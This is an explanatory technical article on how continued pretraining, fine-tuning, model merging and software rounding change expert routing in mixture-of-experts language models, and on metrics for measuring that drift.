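# How fine-tuning and post-training change expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models

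## How does a mixture-of-experts model choose experts, and what does pretraining settle?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Its feed-forward layers consist of many separate sub-networks called experts. A small learned layer, the router, scores the experts for every token (a word or piece of a word) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Because the other experts don't run for that token, a developer can add parameters without adding much computation. For example, OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses 1.3 billion for each token.

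Developers first pretrain a mixture-of-experts model on a large body of general text, which produces the base model. They then train it further, for example to follow instructions or handle a new language. This further training can change which tokens reach an expert, what the expert computes from a token (even one it would have received anyway), and how its output affects the model's answer. Evidence about one of these changes does not show whether the other two occurred.

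### One token through one layer

When a token reaches an MoE layer, the model represents it as a vector of numbers, the hidden state *x*, which already carries information from the preceding text. The router is usually a single matrix, and multiplying it by *x* yields one score per expert. In OLMoE a softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Top-k selection keeps the *k* largest, and the corresponding experts process *x*. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the layer's output as

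$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, E_i(x)$$

where *r(x)* is the list of scores and *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *i*. The model adds *y* to the hidden state and passes the result on to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts. Two occurrences of the same word can go to different experts, because their contexts have given them different hidden states.

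In a layer with four experts and top-2 selection, the router might give a token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax raises *e* to each score (7.39, 2.72, 1.65, 0.37) and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest weights, so they process the token. An expert in a real model outputs thousands of numbers, but if these two output just (1, −2) and (3, 1), the layer's output is 0.61 × (1, −2) + 0.22 × (3, 1), or about (1.3, −1.0).

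The two weights sum to only 0.83 because the softmax assigned the rest to experts that were not selected. Many models rescale the selected weights to sum to one, which here makes them 0.73 and 0.27 and changes the output to (1.5, −1.2). ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* that without rescaling, a token with nearly equal scores across many experts gets a weak output merely because most of the probability went to unselected experts.

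Small changes in the scores shift the experts' weights continuously, but they can also abruptly change which experts run. Raising expert 1's score from 2.0 to 3.0 keeps the same two experts and changes their unscaled weights from 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.81 and 0.11. Raising expert 3's score from 0.5 to 1.1 instead makes it displace expert 2, so expert 3's output replaces expert 2's in the sum.

### Balance, biases and shared experts

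Left to itself, a router tends to overuse a few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with nothing to prevent this. At first every token in the first layer went to a single expert. A second expert later took some of the traffic, and the others remained nearly idle. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the main training objective:

$$L_{LB} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

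Here *N* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and one selected per token, perfectly even use gives a loss of 1, and sending every token to one expert with probability 1 gives 4. OLMoE's pretraining multiplied this term by 0.01. ElKady and colleagues point out that the penalty pushes some tokens away from the experts that suit them best, and that too much of it erodes specialisation.

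The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different method. A sigmoid function maps each expert's score to a value between 0 and 1, independently of the other experts. The router then adds a bias to each value before picking the top *k*, and training lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only selection, and the weights in the sum come from the original values, rescaled to sum to one. With the scores from the example, the sigmoid values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. A bias of 0.15 on expert 3 raises its value to 0.77, above expert 2's, but its weight is still calculated from 0.62. Two checkpoints with the same router matrix could select different experts if their biases differ.

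Developers can stop adjusting the bias before pretraining ends. For Moonshot AI's Moonlight model, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, set the bias update rate to 0.001 in the first two stages of pretraining and to zero in the third. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the bias method but replaces the sigmoid with another function. In its first few layers, a predefined hash of the token's identity determines the experts, so fine-tuning cannot reroute a given token in those layers.

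Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. They are meant to absorb common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 routed experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and always runs a shared expert. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE. They note that adding the shared expert cuts the possible combinations per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. Fine-tuning can change what a shared expert computes, but the expert still processes every token.

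### The models that researchers study

Measuring routing requires access to a model's weights, so the research relies on open models. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) describes the expert layouts of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, and *Beyond Routing* (2026) reports the same expert counts for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. NVIDIA's *Moonlight* page lists 64 routed experts per layer for the Moonlight model. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a later Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee report that the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B selects about 0.06 of its experts, which corresponds to 8 of 128.

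| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 64 | 6 | 2 |

OLMoE's developers trained it from scratch, whereas the Qwen team built Qwen1.5-MoE by upcycling, copying the feed-forward layers of a finished dense model to make the experts and then continuing to train. This difference may affect how much experts specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the experts in Mixtral-8x7B, reportedly also upcycled, each received a nearly equal share of every kind of text. They suspect that starting from identical copies limits how far experts can diverge.

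### How early routing settles

OLMoE's developers used checkpoints saved throughout pretraining to study when the router's choices stopped changing. They ran the same sample of web text through four intermediate checkpoints and the final one, and counted how many of each token's eight selected experts matched the final checkpoint's selection. They call the average share of matches router saturation. It reached up to about 60%, or nearly five experts in eight, after 1% of pretraining, and up to about 80% by the 40% mark. Two random selections would match on 12.5% of experts on average.

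Those figures are maximums, because routing settled at different rates in different layers. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer lagged well behind all the others. The choice of the single top-scoring expert also settled more slowly than the set of eight.

Routing settles early in other models too. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which also used top-8 routing, most layers had passed 70% agreement by the middle of training. But agreement was higher when the researchers counted only the highest-ranked experts, the reverse of the OLMoE result, so it is unclear whether an expert's rank reliably predicts how stable its selection is. The scoring rule also seems to affect how quickly routing settles. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) tested models of 158 and 679 million parameters and found that routing settled noticeably faster with normalised sigmoid scores than with softmax.

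*Ban&Pick* (2025) points out that routing stabilises early in pretraining, while the experts' weights keep changing for the rest of it. An expert can therefore receive much the same tokens for most of pretraining while how it processes them keeps developing. *Ban&Pick* considers this a flaw because pretraining locks in routing decisions before the experts have matured.

Routing is fixed during pretraining only in the sense that it has mostly stopped changing by the end, on text like the pretraining text. "Locks in" is too strong a term because the router's matrix remains trainable, and later training will update it unless the developer freezes it.

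Even a frozen router can select different experts, because its scores depend on the hidden state *x*, which comes from the attention layers and experts earlier in the network. In the four-expert example, expert 2 leads expert 3 by half a point, so any change in *x* that more than closes that gap swaps the two.

### Training after pretraining

Continued pretraining keeps the original objective of predicting the next token but uses different text. For example, in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE on a further 35 billion tokens, drawn evenly from seven languages.

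Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. OLMoE's supervised stage used about 608,000 examples, each shorter than 4,096 tokens, and went through them twice. That makes at most 5 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what the model read in pretraining. The next stage was preference tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This stage used 60,800 pairs and a learning rate one-fortieth of that in the supervised stage.

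In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. The training text therefore depends on the model, unlike in supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. The January 2025 version of OLMoE added a stage of this kind, using programs to check whether answers were correct. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 64.6 to 72.4.

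Any of these stages can use full or low-rank training. Full training can update every weight, including those of the router and the experts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*. One of the matrices in an OLMoE expert is 2,048 by 1,024, with about 2.1 million entries. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together have 49,152 entries, roughly 2% as many.

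Many researchers choose LoRA because it saves memory. ElKady and colleagues compressed the frozen weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to four bits each, trained only the LoRA corrections, and cut peak memory from 70.5 to 17.9 gigabytes. But LoRA can still change routing. Even when the corrections apply only to the attention layers and every router matrix stays the same, they change the hidden states that the routers score.

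### Why describe an expert at all

OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 experts in all, which together contain about a million neurons. Interpretability researchers have tried to explain individual neurons more often than experts, but neurons are hard to describe because many respond to several unrelated things. An expert is a larger unit, and the router limits which inputs reach it. The layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions, so researchers can isolate one expert's contribution and estimate how much it raises or lowers the probability of a particular next word.

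Some experts receive recognisable kinds of input. In one OLMoE layer, Muennighoff and colleagues found an expert that receives words such as "Jesus", "God" and "Quran", another that receives place names and a third that receives words for family members. Herbst and colleagues argue that such topics are too broad, and that experts are better described by narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

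They also report that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than those in dense models. Across 58 concepts, from parts of speech to features of code, a single neuron from the best expert was often enough to detect the concept, while dense models did worse. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each was tested only on tokens the router had sent to it, which were therefore already partly sorted. This matches how the model normally runs, but it means the finding depends on the routing as well as on the expert's weights.

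Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert may return a vector close to zero, in which case it has little effect on the model's output.

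## What makes routing change during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can change an expert's score for a token in two ways. It can update the router's own weights, or it can update other weights in the network and so change the hidden state that the router scores. Let *h* be that hidden state (the *x* of the layer formula), *W* the router's matrix and *z* = *Wh* the list of scores. If training changes the matrix by Δ*W* and the hidden state by Δ*h*, the new scores are (*W* + Δ*W*)(*h* + Δ*h*). Subtracting the old scores leaves

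$$\Delta z = (\Delta W)h + W(\Delta h) + (\Delta W)(\Delta h)$$

The term (Δ*W*)*h* is the change from updating the router alone, and *W*(Δ*h*) is the change from the new hidden state alone. The term (Δ*W*)(Δ*h*) is nonzero only when both have changed, and it is usually small because it multiplies two small changes.

Freezing the router sets Δ*W* to zero, which leaves only the term *W*(Δ*h*). Because of that term, a frozen router can still select different experts. To remove it too, a developer would have to freeze everything before the router.

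In a toy layer with two experts and top-1 selection, a token has the hidden state *h* = (1, 1). Expert A's row of the router matrix *W* is (1.25, 0.75) and expert B's is (0.45, 1.45), so their scores are 2.0 and 1.9 and A processes the token. Fine-tuning the attention layers then shifts *h* to (0.9, 1.1). The scores become 1.95 and 2.00, and the token goes to B although *W* has not changed. If training also raises the first number in A's row by 0.1, (Δ*W*)*h* adds 0.10 to A's score and (Δ*W*)(Δ*h*) subtracts 0.01, so A ends at 2.04 and keeps the token. An update to the router can therefore cancel the effect of a shifted hidden state, though it can also add to it.

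### Changes that leave the scores alone

Many changes in the hidden state have no effect on the router. OLMoE's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, but its router matrix has only 64 rows, one per expert, so at least 1,984 independent directions of change leave all 64 scores in that layer unchanged. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) uses this to split each hidden state into a part that determines the scores and a part that cannot affect them. Across six models, a very small part of the hidden state dominated routing, and that part differed from layer to layer. A change that doesn't affect one layer's router may therefore still affect the next layer's. The selected expert also processes the whole hidden state, so its output can change while the selection stays the same.

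Adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change routing either, because both the softmax and top-*k* selection depend only on the differences between scores (*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). A common shift can matter in models that use sigmoid scores with a selection bias, because the sigmoid compresses high scores more than moderate ones before the router adds the bias. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), in a simplified model of correlated hidden states, the load-balancing loss trains the router so that directions common to all tokens add nothing to the differences between experts' scores. If fine-tuning moves every token along such a direction, routing should hardly change. It is an open question how much of a typical fine-tuning shift lies along such directions.

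### Margins and switches

Whether a small change in the scores replaces one expert with another depends on the selection margin, the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one:

$$\gamma = z_{(k)} - z_{(k+1)}$$

Here *z*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th highest score. In models with a selection bias, the relevant gap is the one between the biased values.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, divide the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own fixed set of experts. The margin is zero on the borders between regions. In a small image model that selects 4 of 32 experts, they picked an input with a large jump in output at the nearest border. The outputs on either side still differed however close to the border they went. They also proved that the first border a randomly moving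 hidden state crosses is almost surely one where only two experts tie, so one expert replaces another. Fine-tuning doesn't move hidden states at random, and Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that structured changes may behave differently.

*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives a guarantee that the selected set cannot change if every score moves by less than half the margin. In the worst case, the last selected expert loses almost half the margin and the first rejected expert gains almost half, which still leaves them in the same order. *ReMoE* (2026) proves the same rule for the router's probabilities. With scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the margin is 0.1, so the guarantee covers changes smaller than 0.05. A's score fell by 0.05 and B's rose by 0.10, so the token switched to B. Larger changes don't always cause a switch. If both scores had risen by 0.3, A would have kept the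 token.

Many margins in real models are so small that rounding errors can change which experts are selected. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded identical weights of Qwen1.5-MoE's chat version into two software packages, one for training and one for generating text. Both used 16-bit arithmetic, but they carried out the calculations differently and so rounded differently. Over 6,000 token positions, the packages selected different sets of four experts in an average of 3.69 of the model's 24 layers. Only 8.0% of positions had the same selection in every layer. Researchers comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version should therefore run both in the same software, or some of the measured drift may be rounding error.

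### How one switch leads to others

When a layer selects a different expert, it adds a different output to the hidden state *h*, so every later router scores its experts from a changed *h*. For example, a switch in layer 5 contributes to Δ*h* in layer 6, where it may close the score gap between two experts and cause another switch. Attention also carries the change to later tokens, whose routing can then change too.

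Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, compressed the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B in several ways, left the routers untouched, and compared the selected experts with the original model's on 100 questions. The overlap between the two top-8 selections shrank in deeper layers. Some of this drop is unavoidable with methods that delete experts the original model would have selected. But the overlap also fell with methods that keep every expert and only approximate its weights. Since no router had changed and no expert was missing, altered hidden states must have caused those switches. Compression differs from fine-tuning, but both change the experts' outputs, and those changes reach later routers in the same way.

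Yu and colleagues' comparison suggests that switches affect the model's predictions too. The differences between the two packages' log-probabilities for possible next tokens had a standard deviation of 0.240 at positions where all 24 layers agreed, and 0.457 where seven or more disagreed. In a dense model, the figure was 0.079. Yu and colleagues suspect that switches at earlier tokens partly explain why the differences were larger than in the dense model even where all layers agreed, since the packages agreed on the routing of all the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens. The evidence is correlational, because they didn't force the packages to use the same experts and check whether the differences went away.

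*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this more directly by keeping the weights and the input fixed and adding noise to the routing. As the noise grew, the model's original first choice for the next word dropped in rank, and its 20 most likely words changed.

But switching experts doesn't always destroy the information that later layers need. *Output Dilution* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect moral content in the outputs of MoE layers, then added noise to the router scores. In 8 of 16 layers, the probes never failed by the study's criterion, even when the noise was about 20 times the normal spread of the scores. Noise in the experts' outputs made the probes fail in every layer. The study also found that information about moral content was spread evenly across the experts, so swapping one for another lost little of it. Next-word prediction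 was more sensitive, probably because it depends on far more than this one kind of information.

### Fine-tuning with a frozen router

Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery*, fine-tuned two models with every router frozen, so any change in routing had to come from *W*(Δ*h*). They trained Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers and selects 2 of 8 experts in each, on about 20,000 coding examples from CodeAlpaca. They trained OLMoE on about 37,000 clinical guidelines from MedGuide. Both models were trained for one epoch with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

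They compressed the frozen weights to four bits and trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention layers, the experts or both. They then compared the share of tokens sent to each expert before and after fine-tuning.

In both Mixtral and OLMoE, training the attention layers changed expert utilisation more than training the experts did. Utilisation was least correlated with the original model's after attention-only training and most correlated after expert-only training. Whenever the attention layers were trained, the changes were largest in the first 4 and last 8 layers of Mixtral and in the first 3 and last 5 of OLMoE's 16 layers. Expert-only training produced smaller, more evenly spread changes that were slightly greater in later layers.

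The attention layers had this larger effect with far fewer matrices to train. An OLMoE layer has 4 attention matrices and 192 expert matrices, three for each expert. But an attention correction applies to every token, while an expert's correction applies only to the tokens routed to that expert, about one in eight in OLMoE.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to where each change enters the network. Attention comes just before the router in each layer, so changing it alters the router's scores in that layer and in every later one. A change inside an expert can affect only the routers in later layers, because the router in its own layer has already selected the experts for that token. This explains the difference between attention and experts, but not the large changes in the first few layers, where an effect that builds up with depth should be weakest. Those layers may have smaller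 margins between expert scores, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the margins.

All settings used the same learning rate, and the routing results don't show whether attention-only and expert-only training taught the models equally well. Attention training may have changed utilisation more partly because it changed the model more overall. The utilisation figures could also understate how many tokens changed experts, because if one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A, the totals stay the same.

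### How training updates the router

If the router is trainable, the main objective affects it through the weights of the selected experts. Training changes each score according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss *L* rises as the score rises. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive this gradient for a layer that rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one. For a selected expert *j* it is

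$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = g_j\Big(a_j - \sum_{i \in S} g_i a_i\Big)$$

where *S* is the set of selected experts and *g<sub>j</sub>* is expert *j*'s weight. The number *a<sub>j</sub>* measures how much the loss would rise if the sum contained slightly more of that expert's output. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the gradient. It lowers the scores of experts whose output is worse for the loss than the weighted average, and raises the scores of those whose output is better.

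Suppose two selected experts have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and their values of *a* are 0.2 and −0.3. The weighted average is 0.065, so the gradients for their scores are about +0.10 and −0.10. Training lowers the first expert's score and raises the second's by the same amount. With top-1 selection and rescaling, the single selected expert's weight is always one, so the gradient is zero and the main objective doesn't train the router.

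The gradient is also zero for an expert that the router did not select, because Jin and colleagues follow the standard practice of treating the selected set as fixed during each update. The token therefore provides no information about whether an unselected expert would have done better. That expert can still be selected later if a selected expert's score falls below its own, or if other tokens that were routed to it change its row of *W*.

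OLMoE instead applies softmax to all 64 experts and doesn't rescale the selected experts' weights, so raising a rejected expert's score lowers those weights. Rejected experts' scores therefore also get a gradient, but it depends on the selected experts' outputs, not on what the rejected experts would have computed.

An expert's small advantage over the others can grow during training. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) shows, for a simplified objective, that once an expert is even slightly better than the others on a token, the router's updates raise its score. The expert then trains on more tokens of that kind and improves on them, which increases its advantage.

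Some developers apply the load-balancing loss again during fine-tuning, which changes routing for reasons that have little to do with the task. Its gradient lowers the scores of heavily used experts and raises those of lightly used ones, whether or not the router selected them for the token. Pretraining data is varied, but a fine-tuning set may consist entirely of code, which overloads the experts that specialise in code from the first step. Suppose one of four experts receives 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each. If the router gives the busy expert a probability of 0.61 for a token and the others 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, the average load weighted by these probabilities is about 47%. The loss lowers the busy expert's score because its load is above that average, and raises the other three scores, even if the busy expert is the best one for the token.

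A selection bias can change routing without any gradient if the developer keeps adjusting it during fine-tuning. For example, two experts might have sigmoid values of 0.73 and 0.62, with the first overloaded and the second underused. At Moonlight's early pretraining rate of 0.001, each step lowers the first expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the second's by the same amount. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, so the order reverses after about 55 steps, even if *W* and *h* stay the same. The developer can prevent this by holding the biases fixed.

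### Evidence from merged models

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. It is a severe test of routing because it changes the routers, attention layers and experts all at once, with no further training to adapt them to one another. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, used a method called WUDI to merge two versions of OLMoE, one fine-tuned on mathematics and one on code. They then compared the merged model's expert selections with those of the two source models.

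In the reported results, 50.11% of selections differed, and 99.98% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer. The average token had 8.02 mismatches across 16 layers. Since 8.02 is 50.1% of 16, the 50.11% figure appears to count layers in which the selected set of experts differed at all. A layer where only one of the eight experts changed would then count as a full mismatch, so the result doesn't mean that half of the experts changed.

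The score changes behind these mismatches were small, less than a tenth of the scores' overall magnitude for over 90% of tokens. The merged router's probabilities stayed close to the originals in the early layers and diverged sharply from layer 11 onwards. Huang and colleagues attribute the divergence to errors that accumulate with depth, and probably also to greater specialisation among experts in later layers.

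One experiment swapped routers between models to separate the router's effect from that of the rest of the model. Putting the merged router into a source model lowered that model's accuracy, and putting the source model's router into the merged model restored much of the accuracy lost in merging. A recalibration method from the same work adjusts the merged router's matrix so that its probabilities match those of the source models more closely. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

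| OLMoE model | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 43.37 | 36.73 |
| WUDI merge | 43.44 | 32.73 |
| WUDI merge, router recalibrated | 44.01 | 33.90 |
| Simple average of weights | 41.20 | 27.67 |
| Simple average, router recalibrated | 41.09 | 28.78 |

The WUDI merge did as well in mathematics as the separate mathematics model even though nearly every token took a different route, so different routing can give equal performance. In code, the merge lost 4.00 points, and recalibration recovered 1.17 of them. Simple averaging lost 9.06 points, and recalibration recovered only 1.11. Huang and colleagues call routing mismatch the primary cause of the damage. These results don't establish that, but they may understate the router's share of the loss because recalibration doesn't completely restore the original routing.

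In one follow-up test, they trained the WUDI merge further on mathematics and code, using ordinary fine-tuning. Its overall score rose from 38.08 to 38.35, but its routing moved further from that of the source models. The average divergence between its router probabilities and theirs grew from 0.00508 to 0.00544.

### When the input changes instead

Routing can also differ between two runs with identical weights if the input differs. A base model usually receives plain text, whereas a chat model receives its prompt inside a template, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. These markers are tokens, so the router assigns experts to them and they count towards utilisation. They also affect the routing of the user's words, because attention carries information from the markers into the hidden states of the tokens that follow.

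If a researcher gives a base model a plain question and gives its chat version the same question inside a template, any difference in routing could come from the training, the template or both. Running both models on the same tokens isolates the effect of training. Researchers can learn more by running each model with and without the template, since fine-tuning trained the chat model to respond to the template's markers and may have changed its routing more when they are present. The same problem arises if each model writes its own answer, because the two texts will soon diverge. Running both models on one saved answer avoids this.

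## How is routing drift measured?

Researchers measure routing drift by running two checkpoints on the same text and comparing their routers' behavior. They can compare how many tokens each expert receives, which experts process each token, the probabilities the routers assign, or which groups of experts tend to process the same tokens. For the same two checkpoints, one comparison can show no change while another shows a complete change.

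### How much each expert is used

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of a layer's selections that go to expert *i* in the base model, and *q<sub>i</sub>* the share after fine-tuning. The total variation distance (TVD) between the two distributions is

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This is the smallest share of selections that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one expert's share falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and another's rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the distance is 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, *m*:

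$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, and gives more weight than TVD to changes in rarely used experts.

Correlation is another option. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, gave the same instructions to the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5-MoE. For each instruction, they calculated how often the router selected each expert in each layer and joined these frequencies into one long vector, *F* for the base model and *G* for the chat model. They then computed the Pearson correlation and averaged it over instructions:

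$$r = \frac{\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)(G_i - \bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)^2}}$$

The correlation stays at 1 if every frequency moves the same proportion of the way towards the average. For example, if shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175, the correlation is still 1, although the TVD is 0.10. A load-balancing loss also pushes utilisation towards the average, so correlation is a poor way to detect its effect.

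These measures don't track which tokens went to which experts. Suppose a layer selects two of its six experts for each token, and the text has two tokens. The base model sends "cat" to experts 1 and 2 and "seven" to experts 3 and 4. After fine-tuning, "cat" goes to experts 3 and 4 and "seven" to experts 1 and 2. In both checkpoints, experts 1 to 4 each receive a quarter of the selections, and experts 5 and 6 receive none. The TVD and JSD are therefore 0 and the correlation is 1, even though both of each token's experts changed.

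### Which experts each token gets

Top-*k* overlap detects this swap. If *S<sub>t,l</sub>* is the set of experts that the base model selects for token *t* in layer *l*, and *S′<sub>t,l</sub>* is the fine-tuned model's set, the overlap over *T* tokens and *L* layers is

$$O = \frac{1}{TL}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{|S_{t,l}\cap S'_{t,l}|}{k}$$

In the example, both intersections are empty, so the overlap is 0. Router saturation, which OLMoE's developers used to study pretraining, is the same measure with the final pretraining checkpoint as the reference.

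Within a layer, the share of replaced experts, 1 − *O*, is always at least as large as the TVD, because utilisation can't change unless some tokens change experts. A large TVD therefore proves that many tokens changed experts, but many can also change experts when the TVD is small. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Moonlight on code with and without a load-balancing loss. The TVD from the base model was nearly the same, 0.317 and 0.315, but the overlap was 0.39 with the loss and 0.48 without it.

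Measured overlap also depends on how many of the top-ranked experts are compared. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared a model trained with exactly eight experts per token with a variant trained with a flexible number. The highest-ranked expert differed for 13.62% of tokens, but the sets of eight differed by 7.08%, or about 0.57 experts per token. Many of the changes were in how the two models ranked experts they both selected.

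Overlap also misses changes in the selected experts' weights, as Muennighoff and colleagues note.

### The chance level

Two routers that selected experts at random would still agree on some of them. Each expert in one selection has a probability of *k*/*N* of appearing in the other, where *N* is the number of experts, so the expected overlap is *k*/*N*. For Moonlight, which selects 6 of 64 experts, that is about 0.09. For Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, it is 0.25. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, rescale the overlap so that chance agreement scores 0 and full agreement scores 1:

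$$\text{score} = \frac{O - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

A raw overlap of 0.50 becomes 0.45 for Moonlight and 0.33 for Mixtral, so the same raw figure means less agreement in Mixtral.

Lee and colleagues roughly checked the chance level of overlap by shuffling the experts' identities in Moonlight's average routing preferences for each training example. The top six experts before and after the shuffle overlapped by 0.104 for mathematics and 0.094 for code.

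The *k*/*N* formula assumes that the router uses all experts equally. If the two checkpoints select expert *i* for fractions *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>i</sub>* of tokens, unrelated selections overlap by Σ*u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*/*k* on average. In a top-1 layer where both checkpoints send 70% of tokens to the same expert and 10% to each of three others, this chance overlap is 0.52, compared with 0.25 from *k*/*N*. Researchers can estimate it by comparing each token's experts in one checkpoint with a different token's experts in the other.

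### Router probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the probabilities of all the experts, including those the router did not select. If *p* and *q* are now the base and fine-tuned routers' probabilities for one token, it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* to track the routing of harmful requests during fine-tuning. They applied it to the last token of each request, whose hidden state can carry information from all the earlier tokens. Changes in the routing of earlier tokens count only if they affect the last one.

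KL divergence and top-*k* overlap can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In the earlier layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and top-2 selection, raising the first score to 3.0 gives a KL divergence of 0.107 but leaves the selected experts the same. Raising the third score to 1.1 instead gives a divergence of 0.024, but it replaces expert 2 with expert 3 and halves the overlap.

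The divergence is also asymmetric because it weights each expert by its base probability, so swapping the two checkpoints changes the result. In a model such as Moonlight, which adds a bias before selecting experts, a change in the bias could alter which experts are selected even when a KL divergence calculated without the bias is zero.

### Groups of experts selected together

Fine-tuning can preserve or break up groups of experts that often process the same tokens. Lee and colleagues measured this effect in Moonlight after fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples of either mathematics or code. They ran the base model and every fine-tuned version on the same held-out sample of about 5,000 tokens per subject.

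One of their training methods adds a bias to the router's scores that favours the base model's choices. They removed this bias before measuring routing drift, because it would have made the trained router's choices look closer to the base model's than they were.

They then built a co-activation graph for each layer. Every expert is a node, and the weight of the edge between experts *i* and *j* is the share of tokens for which the router selects both:

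$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\,i \in S_t \text{ and } j \in S_t\,]$$

The bracket is 1 when both experts are selected and 0 otherwise, so a token routed to six experts adds to the weight of 15 edges. Lee and colleagues kept the heaviest 10% of edges, about 200 of the 2,016 possible pairs. They divided the experts into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for high modularity, meaning more edge weight inside communities than expected from the experts' total edge weights.

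To compare the base model's communities *X* with the fine-tuned model's communities *Y*, they used normalised mutual information (NMI):

$$\text{NMI}(X,Y) = \frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X)+H(Y)}$$

The entropy *H* is the uncertainty about which community a randomly chosen expert belongs to. The mutual information *I* is how much knowing one grouping reduces that uncertainty about the other. Identical groupings score 1. Lee and colleagues averaged the score over all layers.

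In the two-token example, experts 1 and 2 are still selected together after the swap, and so are 3 and 4. The communities are therefore identical and the NMI is 1, although the top-*k* overlap is 0. A high NMI doesn't show that tokens are still routed to the same experts.

### How reliable is the community score?

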